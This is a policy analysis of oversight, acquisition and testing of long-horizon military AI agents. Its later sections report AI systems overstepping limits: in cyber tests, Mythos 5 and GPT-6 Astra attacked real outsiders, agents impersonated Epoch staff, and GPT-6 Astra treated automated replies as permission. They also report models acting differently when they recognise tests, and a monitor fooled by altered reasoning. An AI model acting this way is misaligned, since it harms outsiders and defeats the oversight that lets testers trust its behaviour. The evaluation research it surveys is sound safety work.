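The directive does not cover most long-horizon agents. It explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the Army's planned hacking software, ECHOTRIBBLE, would not need the two senior reviews. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as an agent that writes orders or plans supply routes. An agent that recommends targets is not covered either, as long as a person makes the final choice, even if that person has only seconds to check the agent's work.

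The House Armed Services Committee wants to close part of this gap by extending the policy to AI that influences decisions about force, including planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Planners used to ask software for a way to hit a given target, he said, but now they also ask it which targets to hit and with what. On a human planning staff, people with different expertise can check each other's ideas by objecting to them. An AI model may take the same factors into account, but nobody can easily see how it weighed them.

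Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But Congress has required the Pentagon since fiscal 2024 to tell the defense committees about changes to the directive, and it later required regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 authorization act also addresses waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a think tank on law and AI.

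### From policy to paperwork

The Pentagon must still follow its purchasing rules when it buys an agent that the directive doesn't cover. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, asked whether those rules include guidance on AI for program offices. Programs that consist mainly of software normally follow the Software Acquisition Pathway. The program office first writes the required plans for buying, testing, securing and supporting the product, then builds and releases the software in short cycles.

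Real programs take years, and researchers often can't get their internal documents. Lugo and Davis therefore invented two programs and traced both through the planning phase. One is an AI program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals near the front and recommends targets to a person. The other is conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans for aircrews. Both follow the same purchasing rules, so if a gap causes trouble only for the AI program, the nature of AI is the likely reason.

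Lugo and Davis searched about twenty documents, from binding instructions to voluntary advice, for guidance on five concerns. They rated the guidance on each concern as explicit, partial or absent. An explicit rating required something an office could act on, such as a named responsibility or an event that triggers a review.

The guidance was rated explicit only for testing, because of supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office. An office that overlooked this advice might test an AI model as though it always gave the same answer to the same question. The guidance was rated partial for data, for security and traceability, for upkeep after release, and for human oversight.

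The Pentagon has published many principles on human oversight, which call for accountable people, limits on use and ways to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the software pathway doesn't require an office to document how it will meet these principles, or require anyone to check that it has a way to do so. An office could therefore start building the targeting program without showing that an operator could override it. The omission matters little for the flight planner, because a person can check its route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather, and the software produces the same route from the same inputs.

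Two of the other gaps would be serious for a long-horizon agent. First, the rules don't say how far performance must fall before an office has to retest or retrain a model. An office might also treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs, a particular danger when suppliers replace their models every few months. Second, the rules don't require a record linking each release to the exact data, model weights and settings behind it, so after a bad recommendation, investigators might be unable to tell whether someone had hacked the code, poisoned the data or tampered with the model.

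One of the two researchers made all the ratings because he had the necessary experience in defense purchasing. Another expert might have rated some items differently. Their method also can't measure how often real offices fill the gaps on their own, as the Army did when it asked for a master switch in Project Griffin. They compared AI with ordinary software within the military, so their results don't show that companies do better, and most American companies don't have to write an oversight plan either.

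The ratings may be too generous in one respect. Lugo and Davis say much of the guidance on monitoring a product after purchase comes from the White House memo on buying AI. That memo excludes national security systems, so it would probably not bind a real targeting program.

GAO had already found a similar problem in a June 2023 audit, *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions*. The Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, and GAO recommended that the AI office and the military departments write some. The Pentagon has published more advice since then, including the testing guidance that received the explicit rating. Lugo and Davis's results suggest that the remaining work is to turn this advice into required steps. GAO can examine secret programs and embarrass an agency with its findings, but it can't make the agency act on them.

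### What the incentives reward

Safety culture also depends on what people expect to gain or lose by raising a problem. Hegseth's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy ranks delay as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

The strategy enforces this ranking through budgets and deadlines. Exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review and could lose resources. Suppliers are expected to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The strategy also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Many of the rules on testing and purchasing offer less protection than they seem to, because they are departmental policy and the board can waive them.

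Pressure to use AI also reached individual staff. When GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and make the tools part of their daily work. Some civilian employers apply similar pressure. Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, told its employees in April 2025 that using AI was a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. A civilian manager under such pressure may also keep quiet about an AI agent's mistakes.

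Shopify has a reason to drop unreliable AI, because it loses money if its software fails its customers, who can leave. An officer risks losing part of an exercise's budget if the exercise uses too little AI, but the strategy has no matching penalty for using an agent that turns out to be unreliable. The officer therefore has a reason to adopt an agent and to keep it after an accident. Incentives like these make the military more likely to keep AI capabilities and less likely to examine closely whether it should.

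The strongest internal check on weapons programs has been losing staff. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it worked. The office oversees tests of major programs under realistic conditions and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated and unnecessary work and save more than $300 million a year. The military services have their own test organizations, but these belong to the services that want the weapons.

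The office had not recovered a year later. The Arms Control Association reported that the budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two thirds. That same summer, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that the office also check that autonomous weapons work as expected, which would be difficult with half its former staff.

Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its work assessing the risk of harm to civilians. They also doubt that the Pentagon always has the data to judge what it buys, because suppliers treat the inner workings of their products as trade secrets. The companies selling the technology have also gained influence over the policies for testing and overseeing it. If a program office can't inspect a product and the independent testers lack the staff to test it, the office may have to rely on what the seller says about it.

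The strategy document is good evidence of formal incentives but weaker evidence of behavior, because officers can ignore it and the Pentagon is slow to change its habits. Despite the pressure for speed, Army Cyber Command still practices with its AI agents in an isolated network before giving them more freedom. The document also can't show whether a unit failed to report or correct a known hazard, which would be the clearest sign of poor safety culture.

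### Checks that companies don't face

Armed forces also answer to several authorities that have no counterpart in business.

Military lawyers review new weapons before use. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. The Army and the Air Force also review cyber tools intended as weapons, so a hacking agent that falls outside Directive 3000.09 would still need legal review. But the lawyers consider whether a lawful use is possible, so an agent with a high error rate could pass. Their independence has also come into question. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

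By law, the Pentagon must give Congress's defense committees written notice within 48 hours of conducting a sensitive military cyber operation or using an approved cyber capability as a weapon. It must also send them the results of legal reviews every quarter. The law makes exceptions for training and covert action. By contrast, a bank that runs an AI agent on its own network doesn't have to tell anyone in government unless something goes wrong.

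The committees can also cut off money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how the Senate's authorization bill limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Few company boards have that much power over a department they don't run. However, the committees depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. For example, the Pentagon might send a 48-hour notice that an agent entered a foreign network but leave out that the agent had entered the wrong network first.

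The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate complaints, demand documents and criticize the department's leaders. In December 2025 the office reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Few company employees could publish such a finding about their own chief executive. But President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, and the defense secretary can block an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans if he informs Congress. Long-horizon AI agents would do much of their riskiest work in those two areas.

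A service member who ignores a lawful order or neglects a duty can go to prison, while an engineer at a software company would usually lose a job at worst. But commanders rarely bring charges over mistakes in combat. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members through administrative measures but court-martialed nobody. If an AI agent made the mistake, it would be even harder to prove that one person had neglected a duty, because many people would have contributed to the agent's design, approval and use.

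The military is most clearly ahead of many firms in security. Staff on secret programs need background checks, and classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. Lugo and Davis found the Pentagon's cybersecurity guidance comparatively strong. It makes program managers responsible for security throughout a product's life, requires them to document the effects a breach would have, and calls for repeated checks of suppliers and development tools.

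These controls could have prevented the accidental break-ins by Anthropic's models, because the break-ins depended on an open internet connection. They protect outsiders less when an agent's mission requires it to act outside the network. They are also designed mainly to stop intruders and leaks, so they may do little about an authorized agent that misinterprets its orders.

These authorities subject the military to a good deal of outside oversight, but nearly all of it comes from people in government, and most of the evidence stays secret. Naval Reactors achieved its safety record under similar conditions, but no official has as much authority over the Pentagon's AI agents as the program's director has over the Navy's reactors.

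### Courts, reporters and secret arrangements

Outsiders can still force the military to release some information. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The military is sometimes more open about its contracts than private companies are, because companies can keep their contracts with each other secret and reporters can't file public-records requests with a business such as a bank.

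But lawsuits take time and work best for documents that people already know to ask for. Even the Pentagon's inventories of its AI are secret, according to Toh and Ayoub, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. A reporter who doesn't know that an agent exists can't ask for its test results. A company's product, by contrast, usually has customers who can complain in public.

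Secrecy has also spread to safety work. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the government and AI companies were developing secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Hiding how a safeguard works can make it harder for attackers to get around, but people who can't see it have no way to judge whether it is adequate.

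### Evaluators inside the developers

In late 2026, two AI developers gave outside evaluators unusually close access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff members could have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

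It is unclear whether either arrangement extends to versions for classified networks. Before delivering a government version, the developer could let an evaluator test it on the developer's own computers, though this might require the customer's consent. Separate testing would be worthwhile because the government version may have fewer filters or refuse fewer requests, so results for the public product may not apply to it.

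Once a model has been delivered to the Pentagon, giving an outside evaluator the same access as the developer's employees would not be enough, since even Anthropic's staff couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. An evaluator would need a security clearance and permission from both the Pentagon and the developer. OpenAI has more access through its own cleared staff, and an evaluator with clearance could in principle work beside them, but only if the government agreed.

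If civilians gave up a type of agent and a military kept it, these evaluators might lose access to much of what they can now examine. They could still study the underlying model if the developer sold it for other purposes, but they could no longer observe the long unsupervised runs, which are what would need monitoring.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has begun to fill some of the gaps. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act has a subtitle on AI, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the act's most important provisions. The act also established a committee, led by the deputy secretary and the military's second-ranking officer, to prepare the department for more advanced AI.

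One section discussed in Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness. The requirement applies to the National Security Agency, which reportedly used Mythos Preview while the public could not. A requirement to track AI is weaker than a requirement to stop using it if it is unsafe, but tracking creates records that an inspector or a committee could ask to see.

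Both chambers proposed to go further in fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a single department-wide program for reporting AI failures. The program would cover cases in which a system causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. It would also cover near misses, in which a system could foreseeably have caused serious harm but didn't.

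The program borrows from fields that learned to encourage honest reports. Service members, civilian staff and contractors who report a problem in good faith would be protected from retaliation. Officials would sort each case by whether it needs a response locally, from one program or from the whole department. For the most serious cases, someone would have to write a correction plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before the system continued in use. The defense committees would receive a yearly report through 2031, with an unclassified version.

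This could improve safety culture more than another statement of principles would. At present, when one command's agent fails, another command might never hear of it, and its own agent could soon fail the same way. But the same House proposal also orders a framework for putting new models on the department's systems faster. Unless the reporting official has enough staff to keep up, new models could arrive before anyone has analyzed the failures of the old ones.

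The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in the bill it finished on 10 June. It would put the reviews under Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary acting alone could no longer abolish them. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems the bill covers would have to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill includes its own database of failures and near misses. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

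The committee's bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee was not trying to slow the military down. Much of the language came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The rules therefore had support from people who want more autonomous weapons, which makes the rules more likely to last.

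*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill, while the Senate version was still the committee's text. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), still a bill when it was dated 8 December, appears to be a compromise between the chambers. It includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and on access to the office's annual reports. Negotiators often change or drop what the committees wrote, so the AI provisions in the earlier House and Senate versions are evidence of what lawmakers wanted, not of rules the military has to follow.

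The Banks–Gillibrand bill, formally the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours and worrying behavior by a model within seven days. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. When Vincent reported on the bill in early October, neither chamber had passed it.

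The $100 million reporting threshold could leave out many companies that build agents, because pilots like the Army's Project Griffin are worth far less. Even a major supplier could avoid reporting for years if the regulations counted committed money instead of contract ceilings.

For an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, the House's incident program would probably matter most. The program covers any AI system in the department, while the Senate's rules focus on weapons and the use of force, and it is unclear whether they would cover software that disables computers. If the agent spread to a network outside its orders, the unit would have to promptly tell an official chosen by the defense secretary. The official could order new tests or restrict the agent, and the next annual report to Congress would include the trend. The owner of the damaged network would have no right to be told.

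## What tests can establish about long-horizon military agents

Tests are supposed to find an agent's failures before they appear in incident reports. This gets harder the longer an agent works alone. Each run takes more time and offers more chances for error, and an agent that passed its tests in March may behave differently by May even though nobody has updated it.

### Small errors over many steps

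An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes only about 37 percent of 100-step tasks without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), if an error at one step doesn't affect the others. To complete 95 percent of them without a mistake, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps (p¹⁰⁰ = 0.95 gives a success rate per step of p ≈ 0.9995). For 1,000-step tasks, the limit would be about one in 20,000.

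These figures are only a first approximation because they treat the steps as independent. In real runs, an agent acts on the results of its earlier steps, so one early misreading can spoil everything that follows. But if this agent noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete about 90 percent of its tasks.

A per-step average can therefore mislead. Another agent might make no mistakes in 99 runs, but misunderstand its orders in the hundredth and get every step wrong. It would also get 99 percent of its steps right, but it would complete 99 percent of its runs. A commander might prefer this agent, or might fear a run that goes wrong at every step. Testers have to examine whole runs to tell the two agents apart.

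### Three thousand runs without a failure

A high completion rate isn't enough if the remaining failures are serious, such as an attack on the wrong network. If a serious failure happens in a fraction f of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.001, this chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 runs, so testers need that many runs without a serious failure to support, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If one serious failure occurs, they need about 4,700 runs in total.

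Even with an agent that met this standard, a command that ran 100 missions a day at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a serious failure about every ten days.

Running 3,000 tests is affordable on a simulated network but impossible in live exercises with ships and staff officers. A ten-hour run of Anthropic's Mythos Preview costs an estimated $400, so 3,000 runs would cost $1.2 million, and 100 copies running in parallel would finish in under two weeks. If each mission lasted a week, 100 copies would need about seven months, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

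The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real missions and don't influence one another. Three thousand runs on one simulated network are good evidence about that network but poor evidence about an enemy's. The UK AI Security Institute found that runs did influence one another in its July 2026 cyber test. One agent had left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents had found and used them.

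### Eight assumptions about the system under test

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined how well existing test methods suit agents that help commanders direct forces. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices (distinct test methods, measures or documented requirements). They also held a dozen interviews with experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and sorted them into four groups.

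| Group | What testers assume | How an agent strains the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the relevant behavior into classes and sample each one | It devises new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources of information |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
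| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Small early differences lead to different paths |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behavior without a new version |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text, and errors spread |
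| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | It may be too fast, too opaque or too busy to follow |

An agent that reassigns military units might move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or it might remove the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments, so a tester who samples only one reassignment could approve the agent without seeing the dangerous one.

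Richard and colleagues conclude that agents mainly weaken one part of an assurance case, the argument linking the evidence to the claim, because an agent's behavior in tests no longer represents its behavior in service. Completing every required test may therefore not establish whether an agent is fit to field.

### When test evidence expires

One of the study's five command scenarios shows how evidence can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. In this scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships, aircraft and submarines for a naval task group. It combines reports from radar, aircraft and sonar, decides which sensors to query next, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next.

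Testers might start the agent with a known memory, give it recorded sensor data and compare its picture of the area with what was actually there. Suppose it passes and the navy approves that version, but at sea the agent stores its conclusions alongside its observations without marking which is which. On Monday it concludes that a faint sonar contact is a fishing boat. The next watch officer takes this guess as confirmed, and the agent doesn't send another sensor to check because it sees no gap in its picture. By Friday its choices depend on a week of such conclusions, none of which were in its memory during the tests.

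The navy's records still show the approved version, so nothing triggers a new test. The test evidence no longer applies, but nobody can tell which day it stopped applying. Erasing the agent's memory at every change of watch would restore the tested conditions, but it would also defeat the agent's purpose of giving the next officer a complete picture.

Richard and colleagues suggest that the navy could keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, give it a sample of the same live data, and compare it with the agent at sea. A large enough difference would trigger a new review. They also suggest that the navy could set conditions under which test results expire, and make a particular official responsible for what remains uncertain. But nobody has established how large a difference should trigger a review. The agent at sea should differ somewhat from its frozen copy, because it has learned things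 the copy doesn't know.

### Ten narrower claims

The documented practices can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control. Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that evidence might support if test methods mature.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined role and operating limits | Scenarios sampled from those limits, as for self-driving cars | An enemy is harder to describe than weather or roads |
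| Testers can recognize a bad plan even if the result looks right | Step-by-step review of each run | Labeling the steps is slow and expensive |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | A check whenever the agent calls a tool | A commander's goals are vaguer than formal rules |
| Testers can tell a real change from random variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide unstable behavior |
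| They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and runs with altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| A correction reaches every part of the system in time | Tests of deletion and rollback | Harm can build up before every copy updates |
| Testers can measure and explain how the whole differs from its parts | Tests of the whole system in different arrangements | The number of combinations grows quickly |
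| They can observe what agents pass to one another | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats are still emerging |
| They can trace a failure to its source and follow its spread | Planted faults | A well-formed message can still be wrong |
| They can detect new abilities or goals in a group of agents | Monitoring in tests and in service | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

Some of the most practical methods have serious weaknesses. A language model could review thousands of records of long runs, which people would struggle to do. But in one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the reviewer's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. In another, an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 percent of the time on their own.

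Richard and colleagues left human supervision out of their ten claims because assessing it takes experiments with operators and a stable baseline of the agent's behavior. They do explain that a high approval rate is ambiguous, because officers may approve nearly every recommendation either when the agent is reliable or when approval has become routine. The Pentagon's promise that commanders make every decision in its Agent Network therefore doesn't show how much control they have.

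The study infers these problems from how agents work, without testing a military system. It also relies on public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of these problems.

### Language models in simulated crises

How much an officer's approval matters also depends on what the agent tends to recommend. Researchers have studied this by having language models play leaders in simulated conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early studies from 2024. In one, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now long out of date.

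Payne and a colleague followed in 2025 with a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where players could cooperate or betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results.

For the 2026 study, Payne, a researcher at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Their options ranged from surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only the model whose choice had been replaced.

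No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred but were rare.

The pattern of wins reversed in games with deadlines. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a limit. One model that seemed passive in open-ended crises became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A tester who had used only open-ended crises would have badly misjudged it. But the samples are small, and the crises with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole reversal.

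Experiments like this can show that a model's behavior depends heavily on the situation, and researchers can repeat them cheaply whenever a supplier releases a new model. They are weaker evidence of how a model would advise real commanders. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas a commander can reject a model's advice and may know things the model doesn't. Every game also had a winner, which may have encouraged escalation. A model might also act differently if it recognized that a simulated war had no victims.

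Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Researchers could test AI advice more directly by giving some military staffs an AI adviser and others none, putting them all through the same exercise, and comparing their decisions.

### Agents that harmed outsiders during tests

Testing a long-horizon agent can put outsiders at risk, as AISI learned in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested seven models and that the worst, Mythos 5, acted against real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs.

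The behavior began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security staff saw unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it hadn't explicitly told them not to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions.

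Other testers have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, when agents in another organization's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges with their filters off to find out how common such behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also found a large drop when it replayed one of its own incidents with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it still considered the newer models' rates concerning.

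OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 percent of runs that researchers might be testing its conduct. The newer models did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they recognized the test. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily because it thought the targets weren't real.

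A score of zero doesn't rule out attacks either. By the same arithmetic as before, an agent that never attacked in 500 independent runs could still have a true attack rate of about 0.6 percent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident after adding as many as 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, the model usually said when asked that an attack would do harm, but it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model's answers about its orders are therefore poor evidence of what it will do many hours into a mission.

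Clear limits can still help a great deal. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used ten scenarios especially likely to provoke such attacks. The model attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after the researchers added a sentence forbidding anything not listed as allowed.

In the same scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. A military agent that had lost contact with its headquarters could likewise mistake an automatic acknowledgment for approval.

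### Testing in secret

AISI published its first account a week after it discovered the July incident. AISI and Anthropic then analyzed the behavior separately while sharing their findings, and a few researchers at each could read the complete records. AISI also began sharing the records with METR for an independent review. If a classified agent failed in a similar way, far fewer people could look for the cause.

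Secrecy can also leave the facts investigators need split between organizations. AISI's researchers relied on the model's written reasoning to understand the incident, and said they would need details of its training to explain the cause with confidence. Only the Pentagon could see what Claude Gov did, and only Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, so neither could have fully explained a failure alone.

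Separate secret programs waste evidence too. If ten commands each complete 300 runs of the same agent without a failure and pool their results, they can support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If secrecy prevents pooling, each command can support only a rate below 1 in 100. Pooling works only when the agent, its settings and its missions are similar across commands, but it is much cheaper than having each command run ten times as many tests.

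Armed forces can test agents under conditions that few civilian testers can match, on ranges with military equipment, skilled opponents and jammed communications, and in exercises where officers work under time pressure. These exercises could provide the evidence on human supervision that Richard and colleagues lacked. For instance, trainers could insert bad recommendations into an agent's output and count how many the officers reject.

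A closed range also protects outsiders, and AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Secret tests may be harder for a model to recognize, since its training data would contain no public description of them. Secrecy therefore hinders the search for rare failures, which takes a great many runs, more than it hinders learning how officers and agents work together.

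Realistic exercises help only if someone has time to design them and study the results. The Pentagon's operational test office, which has lost about half its staff, would have to oversee much of this work. Testers would need to repeat it whenever a supplier replaced the model or an agent's accumulated memory changed its behavior too much.
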